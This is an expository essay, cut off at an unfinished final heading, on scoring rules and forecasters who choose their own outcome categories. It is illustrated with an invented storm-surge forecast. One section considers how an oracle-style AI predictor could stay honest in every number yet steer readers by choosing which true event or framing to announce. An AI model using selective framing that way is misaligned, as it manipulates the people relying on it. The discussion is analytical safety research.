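# Forecasters that choose their own outcome categories and event definitions

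## What a scoring rule fixes and what it takes as given

A probability forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, such as a 30% chance of rain this afternoon. A scoring rule is a formula for grading the forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the early scoring rules around 1950, and their use has since spread to economics, forecasting tournaments and machine learning. The rules people trust are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score if and only if it reports the probabilities it believes.

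Strict propriety concerns the probabilities a forecaster reports, but the wording of the forecast determines what they are probabilities of. Usually someone else lists the possible outcomes and the forecaster assigns the probabilities. Some forecasters also write the list, a freedom the scoring rule was never meant to control. Could such a forecaster change what its reader believes or does without misstating any probability, just by choosing among true forecasts?

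### One storm, four heights

Suppose a weather office is watching a storm approach a coastal town. The danger is the surge, the water that wind pushes inland from the shoreline. The office has probabilities for the peak height, and a record of how high past storms pushed the water. (The figures are invented.)

| Peak surge | This storm | Past storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m | 50% | 80% |
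| 1 to 2 m | 24% | 14% |
| 2 to 3 m | 16% | 4% |
| Over 3 m | 10% | 2% |

The past frequencies are a baseline distribution, a fixed reference forecast against which one can measure how much a new forecast adds.

The outcome space is the set of all possible outcomes, at the finest level anyone distinguishes. Here those outcomes are the four height bands. An event is a set of outcomes with a name and a probability. For example, "the surge exceeds 2 m" covers the top two bands and has probability 26%. A partition divides the outcome space into categories, called cells, exactly one of which will occur. Merging cells coarsens the partition, and splitting them refines it. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) partitions rainfall into dry, light and heavy, using thresholds in millimetres. The score it studies then depends only on which categories the forecast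 and the observation fall into. Similarly, surges of 3.1 m and 6 m would count as the same result in the table above.

"Over 2 m" still can't be graded without a location, a deadline and a specified gauge. The event definition is the wording, threshold, time window and data source that decide whether the event counts as having happened, and small differences in it can change the probability considerably. The US National Weather Service defines its probability of precipitation as the chance of at least 0.01 inch, normally over 12 hours, at any given point in the forecast area, generally a county. The US National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Products* page describes a surge warning as a danger of life-threatening flooding *somewhere* within the specified area, generally within 36 hours. "Somewhere" is an easier condition to meet than "at a given point", so two offices with identical beliefs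 about a storm would correctly publish different percentages under the two conventions.

### Why the true probability wins

The first scoring rule was a response to gaming. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters often find it easier to study how their forecasts will be scored than to study the weather, and so end up "playing the system". Brier's score squares the difference between each category's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if the category occurred, 0 if it did not), adds up the squares over the categories and averages the totals over occasions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

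With only two categories the second squared difference repeats the first, so for yes-or-no events Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, use the simpler penalty $(x-q)^2$, where $q$ is the reported probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. That is half of Brier's original figure, and the halving makes no difference to incentives. Let $p$ be the probability the forecaster actually believes. The expected penalty for reporting $q$ is then

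$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster's report $q$ does not affect the term $p(1-p)$. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability is the unique best choice.

For the event "over 2 m", with $p=0.26$, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.1924. Reporting 10% to sound calm raises the expected penalty to 0.218, and reporting 50% to sound alarmed raises it to 0.25.

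Plausible formulas can fail this test. Suppose the office's reward equaled the probability it had given to the result that occurred. If the office believed the probability of serious flooding was 0.26 and announced $q$, its expected reward would be $0.26q + 0.74(1-q)$. This is largest at $q=0$, so the office would do best to announce a probability of zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about a linear score for continuous quantities, which they call improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

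Gneiting and Raftery also give the general definition. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who reports the distribution $P$ and believes $Q$. The rule $S$ is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P=Q$. The other rule that matters here is the log score, which they trace back at least to Good in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is also strictly proper. Unlike the Brier score, it depends only on the probability given to the cell that occurred. It also penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

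Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery write every rule so that higher is better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that most of the more recent work treats lower as better. From here on, lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better.

### "Let the outcomes be"

The algebra compares one report with another for a single event that stays put. Nowhere does it compare one event with another. The same goes for partitions with many cells, where the expected Brier score comes to

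$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2 + \sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2.$$

Again the forecaster controls only the last sum, *provided* somebody has already settled what $j$ ranges over.

Formal papers on scoring rules take the set of outcomes as given from the start. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) begins by letting the outcomes be "a finite, exhaustive, and mutually exclusive set". Gneiting and Raftery begin their treatment of categories with a finite number $m$ of mutually exclusive events. Brier writes that the categories "are chosen to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive", without saying who chooses them. This omission presumably mattered little in 1950, because the forecasts Brier scored concerned precipitation over fixed six-hour periods, so forecasters could vary only the probabilities they gave.

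Strict propriety holds for every partition, so a forecaster that has picked its own categories still does best to report honest probabilities for them. The theorem does not cover how the forecaster chooses those categories. Gneiting and Raftery come close to this issue when they warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, a condition that no longer holds when a forecaster chooses the situations.

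### How fine, where to cut, what to name

Someone who writes the list of outcomes makes three separate decisions, and a scoring rule that controls one may not control the others.

The office chooses how fine its categories are. It could publish all four bands, or it could merge everything above 1 m and announce an even split between "under 1 m" and "over 1 m". The merged forecast is true, but it hides the fact that a fifth of the probability above 1 m is for surges over 3 m. The choice also affects the score. Forbes (2012) points out in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* that the Brier and log scores implicitly reward a forecaster relative to a baseline that gives every listed category an equal probability. With four bands, that baseline puts 25% on a surge over 3 m. With only "under 3 m" and "over 3 m", it puts 50% there. Both figures come from the number of categories and don't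 reflect anyone's beliefs about storms.

*Where the boundaries lie.* Hold the number of cells at three and the office can still choose among these:

- under 1 m, 50%; 1 to 2 m, 24%; over 2 m, 26%
- under 1 m, 50%; 1 to 3 m, 40%; over 3 m, 10%
- under 2 m, 74%; 2 to 3 m, 16%; over 3 m, 10%

With cuts at 1 m and 2 m, the worst category has about a one-in-four chance. Moving the upper cut to 3 m leaves the worst category with only a small chance. Cuts at 2 m and 3 m put well over half the probability in the lowest category, and the reader can't see that a third of that probability is for more than a metre of water. Choosing an event definition is also a choice of categories, since changing the time window or the gauge moves a boundary in a larger outcome space that includes times and places.

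A forecaster chooses which events to mention, and doesn't have to cover every category in a partition. Most public forecasts describe only one event, in a sentence or two. Four bands can be combined into fourteen events that are neither certain nor impossible, and the office may mention any of these and leave out the others.

Real agencies often make these decisions, and for good reasons. The National Hurricane Center's flooding map shows the water level that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded, which the agency describes as a reasonable worst case. For the storm in the table, that map would show 3 m. Another of its graphics gives a range of peak heights for each stretch of coast and colours it by the top of the range. The colours are coarser than the ranges, since 3–5 feet, 3–6 feet and 2–4 feet can all be yellow.

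### True in every number

These three freedoms are easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of forecasters reporting probabilities they do not believe. Prize contests are the standard case. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters who think an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9, with a prize only for the better score. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 wins only when the event fails to happen, which she gives a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she gives an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball games said he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit.

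Misreporting can also influence people's decisions. Hudson retells an example in which a decision-maker wants a particular outcome and must choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of producing it and the other with a 25% chance. A forecaster whose log score depends only on the action taken does better by announcing 20% for the first action, because this leads the decision-maker to choose the second, whose result is easier to predict.

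In both stories, the stated probability differs from what the forecaster believes. A designer can try to correct this by changing how the forecaster is paid, as Witkowski and colleagues and Hudson each set out to do. A truthful forecast has no such mismatch, because every stated probability equals what the forecaster believes. Here are some truthful one-line forecasts of the same storm, each with the share of past storms that fit the description.

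| Announcement | This storm | Past storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The surge stays under 3 m | 90% | 98% |
| The surge stays under 2 m | 74% | 94% |
| The surge exceeds 1 m | 50% | 20% |
| The surge lands between 1 and 3 m | 40% | 18% |
| The surge exceeds 2 m | 26% | 6% |
| The surge exceeds 3 m | 10% | 2% |

"A 90% chance that the water stays under 3 m" sounds like an all-clear, while "a one-in-ten chance of more than 3 m" sounds like a reason to leave town, but a reader can derive either statement from the other by subtraction. Subtraction usually can't turn a forecast for one water level into a forecast for another. A resident who hears only the 90% figure can't work out that the chance of more than 2 m is 26%, which might be the number that matters if the front door is 2 m above the normal waterline.

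Compared with past frequencies, this storm is 2.5 times as likely to exceed 1 m, more than four times as likely to exceed 2 m and five times as likely to exceed 3 m. An office can raise alarm by announcing the event with the largest multiple, or avoid it by announcing the event with the highest percentage. Neither statement would be false, and a strictly proper score on the announced event would not penalize the office for either choice.

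### Why AI safety researchers might care

One old proposal for making powerful AI safe is to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Part of the appeal comes from the mathematics above. Hudson writes that a strictly proper rule makes honesty "the only optimal response" when predictions cannot affect what they predict, which seems to leave no room for a hidden aim to influence the answers. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, hope for an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own predictions, because such a system would have only one valid prediction to make. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Scientist AI" whose answers depend only on its prior, model class and data. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the design, says in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*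 (2026) that training gives the predictor no incentive to influence what happens next.

These writers have studied the objection about self-fulfilling predictions most. If share prices would rise when a trusted oracle forecast a rise, and fall when it forecast a fall, then either forecast would be correct and something has to select between them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, accepts this and the more general point that an oracle's answers affect the world through the people who act on them.

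The storm surge case differs because the water reaches the same height whatever the office publishes, so no announcement is self-fulfilling. The table still contains six valid announcements. There is "only one valid prediction" for each question, but a system that also writes the question can choose among several, and the scoring rule alone does not remove that choice. This does not by itself make the system dangerous, since it would still need a reason to prefer one true announcement over another, and the Scientist AI argument is aimed mainly at removing that reason.

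## Which categories a scored forecaster would choose

If the storm office writes its own list of outcomes, its report has two parts: a partition $\pi$, and the probabilities $q$ it gives to the cells. Suppose for now that the office wants only the best expected score. Whatever partition it picks, strict propriety makes its true probabilities for those cells, $p_\pi$, the only best report. So

$$\max_{\pi,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}[S(\pi,q)] = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[S(\pi,p_\pi)],$$

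and the office will be honest about every number while it looks for the partition on which honesty pays best.

With a single event, an office can change the $p(1-p)$ term in its expected Brier penalty only by choosing a different event. That term is 0.25 for "over 1 m", 0.1924 for "over 2 m" and 0.09 for "over 3 m", so an office that wants a low penalty will choose the 3 m event and report its probability honestly. The term is also 0.09 for "the surge stays under 3 m", so the office can word the announcement as an all-clear or a warning without changing its expected penalty.

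### Merging cells improves the score

Under the log score, an honest forecaster expects $\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. This is minus the entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Entropy obeys a chain rule. Suppose each fine cell sits inside one coarse cell $c$, which has probability $P_c$. Then

$$H(\text{fine}) = H(\text{coarse}) + \sum_c P_c\, H(\text{fine} \mid c).$$

The last sum is the average uncertainty that remains once the coarse cell is known. It can't be negative, so coarsening never lowers the expected log score, and raises it whenever two cells that are merged together both have positive probability. If the office publishes only a cut at 2 m, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.64, and the office's expected score rises by that amount.

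The Brier score gives the same result with a simpler derivation. A forecaster who reports honestly expects a penalty of $1-\sum_j p_j^2$. Merging cells with probabilities $a$ and $b$ replaces $a^2+b^2$ with $(a+b)^2$ in the sum, so the expected penalty falls by $2ab$.

| What the office publishes | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four bands | −1.213 | 0.657 |
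| Cuts at 2 m and 3 m | −0.746 | 0.417 |
| One cut at 1 m | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| One cut at 2 m | −0.573 | 0.385 |
| One cut at 3 m | −0.325 | 0.180 |
| "Something will happen" | 0 | 0 |

(The penalties use Brier's original formula, so those for a single cut are double the figures above.)

The forecast in the bottom row gets a perfect score but contains no information. No organiser would accept it, but if the organiser only sets a minimum number of categories, the office can still choose the ones that give it the best score. If it must publish at least two, it cuts at 3 m, because that split puts the most probability in one category. If it must publish at least three, it cuts at 2 m and 3 m, because splitting unlikely outcomes worsens the score only slightly. This list is fairly useful to a worried resident, since it merges the two low bands and keeps the dangerous ones apart. With a storm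 that would probably exceed 2 m, the same office would merge the dangerous bands first.

The two rules agree about every merger, but for some pairs of partitions, neither can be made by merging cells of the other. For example, merging cells in the three-cell list with cuts at 2 m and 3 m can't produce a single cut at 1 m, and the rules disagree about this pair. The log score favours the single cut, while the Brier score favours the three cells. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, describe refinement as a partial order for this reason, since it ranks some pairs of partitions but can't rank others without an added objective. They use partitions to represent what an observer knows, and prove that a chain rule holds for any information measure built on expected loss, including Shannon entropy. Finer partitions are good for the forecaster in their setting, because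 learning more before answering a fixed question never raises the expected loss. Having to answer a finer question, however, never lowers it.

### Paying for the gain over a baseline

An obvious repair is to stop paying for the raw score and pay for the improvement over a baseline distribution. "Something will happen" then earns nothing, because the baseline gets it right too. If the baseline gives cell $j$ probability $b_j$, the expected log gain is

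$$\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{b_j},$$

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has its own chain rule: the gain on the fine cells equals the gain on the coarse cells plus the average gain inside each coarse cell. Every piece is zero or more, so now it is refining that never hurts.

| What the office publishes | Expected log gain over past storms | Expected Brier gain over past storms |
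| --- | --- | --- |
| All four bands | 0.277 | 0.121 |
| Cuts at 1 m and 2 m | 0.276 | 0.140 |
| One cut at 1 m | 0.223 | 0.180 |
| One cut at 2 m | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| One cut at 3 m | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| "Something will happen" | 0 | 0 |

The log score reverses the order of the single cuts and ranks the full table first. Under the Brier score, however, the expected gain is $\sum_j (p_j-b_j)^2$, and merging two cells that are both above the baseline increases the gain because it adds their differences before squaring. All three bands above 1 m are more likely than in past storms, so the office does best by merging them.

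This is a general problem with the alternatives to the log score. The gain from any smooth proper rule is a Bregman divergence. In *Information Measures*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) study which divergences can never grow when data are processed, for instance by merging categories. They prove that with three or more categories, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only Bregman divergence, up to a constant multiple, that meets even the weaker requirement of not growing when the processing loses nothing relevant to telling the two distributions apart. With two categories, many others meet it, including the one for the Brier score, but the only possible merger then puts every outcome in a single category.

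Even the log version rewards detail unevenly. Dropping the line at 3 m lowers the office's score by only 0.0015, because the forecast splits its probability above 2 m between the lower and higher bands eight to five, close to the two-to-one split among past storms that exceeded 2 m. The score measures how far the forecast departs from the baseline, not what the reader stands to lose. For a resident, the difference between 2.5 m and 4 m of water may matter more than anything else in the table.

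The baseline also has to stay the same when the categories change. It doesn't in the Baseline score used by Metaculus, a public forecasting website, which compares each forecast with equal shares for all listed options. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, equal shares earn 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On that scale, the surge forecast has an expected score of about 13 for four bands, 0 for a cut at 1 m, 17 for a cut at 2 m and 53 for a cut at 3 m, so the office would again have a reason to choose the lopsided cut. An office that writes its own options could also raise its expected score by adding ones it considers impossible, which a forecaster answering a finished question can't do. If it cut at 3 m and added six bands above 30 m, all of which it considered impossible, the baseline would put three quarters of its probability on them and the expected score would rise from 53 to 84.

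So the baseline needs to cover the finest outcome space, and adding its probabilities gives the baseline for any coarser list. Someone has to decide how detailed that space is. Refining the categories never lowers the log gain, so an office free to choose would keep adding distinctions, such as ten-centimetre bands, the hour of arrival and individual streets, as long as its beliefs about each new one differed from the baseline. But a designer who can fix the space and supply a baseline for all of it could also require probabilities for all of it, and the office would no longer choose its own categories. The repair is therefore useful only where full reporting is impractical.

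It also does not address the choice of topic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the local ferry runs on 95% of days, and the office has just heard that tomorrow's sailing is off, so it puts the chance of a sailing at 1%. The office's expected log gain on that event is about 2.9, ten times what it can expect on the surge, yet anyone who phoned the harbour would have the same information. A forecaster that can pick its topics will look for those where the baseline is weakest, which may be topics on which nobody lacks information.

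### Choosing which questions to answer

Forecasting tournaments offer a milder version of this freedom, since the organisers write the questions but participants usually decide which ones to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier penalty should skip some questions even if they know the true probability exactly. If their average so far is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ below one half, they should skip every question whose true probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$.

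An office with an average of 0.16, which corresponds to $p=0.2$, should decline to forecast "over 1 m" and "over 2 m" and answer only "over 3 m". A forecast of 50% for "over 1 m" scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so publishing it would certainly worsen the average.

Scoring people against each other removes part of the problem if everyone answers the same questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the unavoidable part of the squared error, the $p(1-p)$ term, is then the same for all contestants and cancels when one subtracts their totals. Witkowski and colleagues build this condition into their model of competitions, in which every forecaster reports on every event.

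When forecasters choose their own questions, they are scored against the crowd, so they can gain the most on questions where the crowd's forecast is worst. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen. Correcting the crowd improves on its Brier penalty by a few thousandths at most, while Sempere and Lawsen say that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question. A forecaster protecting an average relative score would therefore skip the question. Sempere and Lawsen accept that some skipping is harmless, since it may direct attention to where it does the most good.

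Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them makes the correction worth publishing, because any expected improvement adds to the total. But it also means that a participant who knows nothing about a question gains by copying the crowd. Squared error is convex, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Lawsen and Sempere report that one of them, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that under the points system of the time a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median with no thought.

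### What a skipped question costs

A tournament that lets forecasters skip questions has to decide how to score the skipped ones, even if it just leaves them out of the average. Metaculus now ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores. A Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question. A skipped question counts as zero, the same as an average performance. Metaculus makes prize money grow with the square of the sum to encourage entrants to answer every question, and it hides the crowd's forecast at first on many questions so that nobody can copy it.

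*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a 15-month contest to forecast disease outbreaks. People who hadn't yet answered a question received the median score of those who had, so they had a reason to answer one once they expected to beat the median. The 562 participants answered an average of 10 of the 61 questions.

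Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, propose a much harsher rule, which gives forecasters the worst possible Brier penalty, 2, for each day without a forecast. A blind 50% on a yes-or-no question receives a penalty of only 0.5, so everybody would answer every question. Some of those answers would contain no information but would still be included in the crowd average.

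Metaculus also awards medals for average Peer score. According to Metaculus, ranking by plain average put lucky forecasters with fewer than five questions at the top, and requiring at least 30 questions produced winners who had answered between 30 and 40. The site settled on adding imaginary questions, each scored zero, to bring anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40. It concedes that the average may still discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It has floated the idea of having forecasters irreversibly declare whether a question counts before they first predict on it.

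Weighting a score by participation can make a strictly proper score improper. Good Judgment Open, another public site, multiplied a forecaster's relative Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime for which they had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks in, on a question that otherwise runs for a year. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks are its whole lifetime, whereas otherwise they are only 2 weeks out of 52. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. Metaculus avoids this by averaging scores over the time until the scheduled closing date and scoring zero for the days after an early resolution.

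The other approach is to correct statistically for the difficulty of events. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, note that a given probability earns the same score whether a game is between evenly matched teams or between the best and worst in the league. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world politics in which over 4,300 people made about 458,000 forecasts. Participants could choose their questions, and almost two thirds of the possible person-and-question pairs had no forecast. The model, which borrows from exam statistics, estimates each person's skill, each event's difficulty, and how sharply each event separates good forecasters from bad ones. Skill estimates from the first three years predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than the earlier Brier scores did. The method requires that all the events call for one common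 skill and that enough people forecast each event to estimate its difficulty. It therefore can't estimate the difficulty of an event that a forecaster has just invented and nobody else has forecast.

Changing the categories can reverse a ranking, and organisers can also distort scores by how they select questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models forecast simulated worlds, drew equal numbers of questions from different bands of true probability. Its toy example shows why this can be unfair. Suppose an event has a 10% chance in four worlds out of five and a 60% chance in the fifth, and the forecaster cannot tell which kind of world it is in. The best forecast is 20%. If the organisers then pick equal numbers of questions from both kinds of world, the event happens 35% of the time in their sample, and the best forecast looks too low. Selecting on something the forecaster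 can see, such as the time horizon, does not cause this problem. Reweighting to correct for the draw within the main set of questions changed the average excess Brier penalty only from 0.141 to 0.143, but reweighting cannot undo the organisers' first step of sorting questions into sets by true probability.

### Do forecasters respond to any of this?

The theory describes a forecaster that cares only about its score. It can't show that real forecasters behave that way, and I don't think the tournament literature has settled whether they do. Bo and colleagues write that one can "safely assume" that people choose questions strategically, favouring those they find easy or know something about. That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, examined forecasters' choices and found that good forecasters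 tend to select *more* questions than bad ones. I would expect the opposite if picking a few easy questions were the main way to get a good record.

*Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence, from two experiments with online novices. In the first, 307 people ranked 25 questions and then forecast their top three, but half were wrongly told that the questions had been assigned at random. Accuracy did not differ between the groups. In the second, which is closer to the theory, 270 people each forecast three questions from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25. People with more choice picked subjects they felt they knew better, with self-rated prior knowledge averaging 1.55 with no choice and 2.12 with the full menu, but their Brier scores showed no detectable improvement. The top 10% of forecasters shared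 a $500 bonus, which gave people some financial reason to choose near-certain questions, but apparently too few did so to shift the average. However, the experiment could only have detected a medium-sized or larger effect, and novices on a one-off task have had little time to learn what a score rewards.

Experienced forecasters sometimes respond to the scoring, at least when choosing what to report. One example is the basketball contest winner who modelled rival entries. Sempere and Lawsen quote another, a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell. This forecaster said that a "yes" on an antitrust question would bring a lot of points, while a "no" might be five years away, when the points would probably not matter to them.

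They also show a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability started far too high, roughly as the participation rule would reward. They doubt that anyone planned this. Forecasters treat their scores as feedback, and Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site, so habits that raise scores can spread among people who have never studied the scoring formula, much as training on a reward can shape a language model.

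## Whether any set of categories is neutral

If one set of categories were correct, an organiser could require it and treat every other set as slanted. But the organiser would need a reason to call it correct that doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Accuracy might provide that reason. Perhaps a better forecaster outscores a worse one under every set of categories, so the choice of categories changes the scores but never the ranking.

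### Two offices change places

Suppose two offices forecast another storm, and the first row gives the true chances. (The figures are again invented.)

| | Under 1 m | 1 to 2 m | Over 2 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True chances | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Office A | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Office B | 48% | 26% | 26% |

Under the Brier score, an office's error is the squared distance between its forecast and the true chances, and under the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true chances from the forecast. Here are both errors for the full table and for a coarser list with a single cut at 1 m.

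| | All three bands | One cut at 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance, office A | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Squared distance, office B | 0.0096 | 0.0128 |
| Log error, office A | 0.035 | 0 |
| Log error, office B | 0.013 | 0.013 |

B is more accurate on the full table under either score. After the merger, A is exactly right, because its only mistake was in how it divided the 60% above 1 m. The ranking reverses even though neither office has changed its forecast.

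B's squared distance also grows, although B now has an easier question. B had put both upper bands 4 points too low, and the Brier score penalises the combined error more heavily than the two separate errors, just as it rewarded combined gains over a baseline. The log error stays at 0.013. B and the true chances both divide the probability above 1 m evenly between the two bands, so the merger removes no information that helps distinguish B's forecast from the true chances. Jiao and colleagues proved that the log error is essentially the only Bregman divergence that stays the same through every merger of this kind.

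The proof starts from such lossless mergers. If they leave the error unchanged, the function that generates the divergence must split into two parts. One depends on the merged cell's total probability, and the other depends on how that probability divides inside the cell, weighted by the total. The order of the cells can't matter either, so the function must take the same form whichever pair is merged first. These conditions give an equation that essentially only Shannon's entropy solves, and entropy generates the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

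The Bregman divergence generated by $-\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}$ also never grows under merging, so the theorem cannot be shortened to say that only the log error has this property. Each cell contributes $(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2/(2\sqrt{q})$ to the total, where $p$ is the true chance and $q$ the forecast. This divergence fails the theorem's condition because it can shrink when a merger loses nothing, as when B's error falls from 0.0054 to 0.0046. The condition rules out shrinking as well as growing because it also covers the reverse step of splitting a cell in a fixed ratio.

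This consistency is useful for comparing several levels of detail. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte, 2026) uses the theorem to justify a measure of residential segregation built from the same divergence. In its fictional example, splitting two districts into four cities contributes 22.7% of the total information, with 20.9% from the southern district and 1.8% from the northern one. Such a measure shows how much information each distinction adds, but not whether anyone needs that distinction.

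The theorem also doesn't prevent rankings from reversing, since merging categories can lower A's log error while leaving B's unchanged. No strictly proper score can prevent this. Suppose a third office, C, forecasts 50%, 20% and 30%. Of A and C, only A is exact with a single cut at 1 m, and only C is exact with a single cut at 2 m. A strictly proper score must therefore favour A in the first case and C in the second, so however it ranks them on the full table, at least one of the mergers changes that ranking.

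An office that gave the true chance of every band would never lose, whichever list of bands was used. Reversals therefore happen only when both forecasters are imperfect, as real forecasters are.

### Restating without losing anything

In 1975 the philosopher David Miller argued that rankings can reverse even without the loss of detail that merging causes. Suppose forecaster A puts both the morning and the evening tide 1 m too high, while forecaster B gets the morning right and puts the evening 1.2 m too high. A's errors total 2 m and B's total 1.2 m, so B looks better. The same forecasts can also be expressed as the morning level and the change from morning to evening. A is then 1 m out on the morning and right about the change, while B is right about the morning and 1.2 m out on the change. A's errors now total 1 m and B's still total 1.2 m, so A looks better. Squaring the errors before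 adding them gives the same reversal.

Anyone can convert either description into the other by adding or subtracting. One might still object that each forecaster does better on one of the two tides, so the verdict was always going to depend on how one trades them off. An example that Karl Popper published avoids this objection. Eyre (2023) reproduces it in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, with $p = y-2x$ and $q = 2y-3x$:

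| | $x$ | $y$ | $p$ | $q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First prediction | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Second prediction | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first prediction is closer to the truth on both $x$ and $y$, but the second is closer on both $p$ and $q$. Reweighting the errors within either pair doesn't resolve this conflict. One can't dismiss $p$ and $q$ as artificial combinations of $x$ and $y$ either, because $x = q-2p$ and $y = 2q-3p$ are also combinations of $p$ and $q$. Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper didn't believe that physics was "tottering", though he wrote that one was tempted to say so, and he knew of no general way around the result.

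Eyre answers that closeness means nothing until someone states how uncertain the measurements are. If the errors in $x$ and $y$ are independent and equally large, the errors in $p$ and $q$ are strongly correlated. Once the calculation includes that correlation, the second prediction fits about 7.3 times worse than the first, whether described by $x$ and $y$ or by $p$ and $q$. Eyre proves this for linear changes of variables with bell-shaped errors, and argues that it extends to other cases.

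The method makes the two descriptions of the tides agree, but whether A or B fits better depends on the measurement errors one assumes. If the morning and evening gauges have independent errors of equal size, B fits better in both descriptions. If the errors in the morning level and in the daily change are independent and equal, A fits better in both. Which assumption holds for real gauges is an empirical question, so Eyre has removed some of the arbitrariness. But the method compares only how well predictions fit measurements, and people use tide forecasts for other purposes. Someone who ties up a boat in the morning and must decide how much rope to leave should prefer A, whose change is exactly right, whatever errors the gauges have.

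In *The language dependence of accuracy*, Barnes accepts Miller's result and proposes comparing theories by the soundness of the measurement procedures that produced them. Soundness may well stay the same when the description changes. But the storm office could have used an excellent procedure to produce all six of its announcements, so we could not use this standard to choose among them.

Full probability forecasts are less vulnerable to restatement than single predictions. I. J. Good replied to Miller in 1975 that the ratio of two probability densities doesn't change under any smooth, reversible change of quantities. So if both forecasters publish a complete distribution over morning and evening levels, rewriting both distributions in terms of the change during the day doesn't affect the difference between their log scores. But if they publish probabilities only for particular events, the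 comparison can again depend on which events they choose. "The evening tide exceeds 2 m" and "the water rises by more than 1 m during the day" belong to the same outcome space, but a forecaster can be accurate about one and badly wrong about the other.

Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, tries to extend Miller's reversal to the Brier score. The philosopher James Joyce had argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because, for any that don't, there are some that do and are more accurate whatever happens. Someone who gives a claim 1/2 and its negation 1/4 does worse in every case than someone who gives them 5/8 and 3/8. Fitelson defines two new quantities, convertible to and from the original truth-values, on which the first person does better in every case. The reversal needs a nonlinear conversion, and it assumes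 that anyone who estimates the old quantities must accept the converted numbers as estimates of the new ones. Fitelson notes that this assumption fails for expected values under such a conversion. A forecaster's probability for an event is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so ordinary Brier scoring seems safe from this reversal.

### Natural and simple categories

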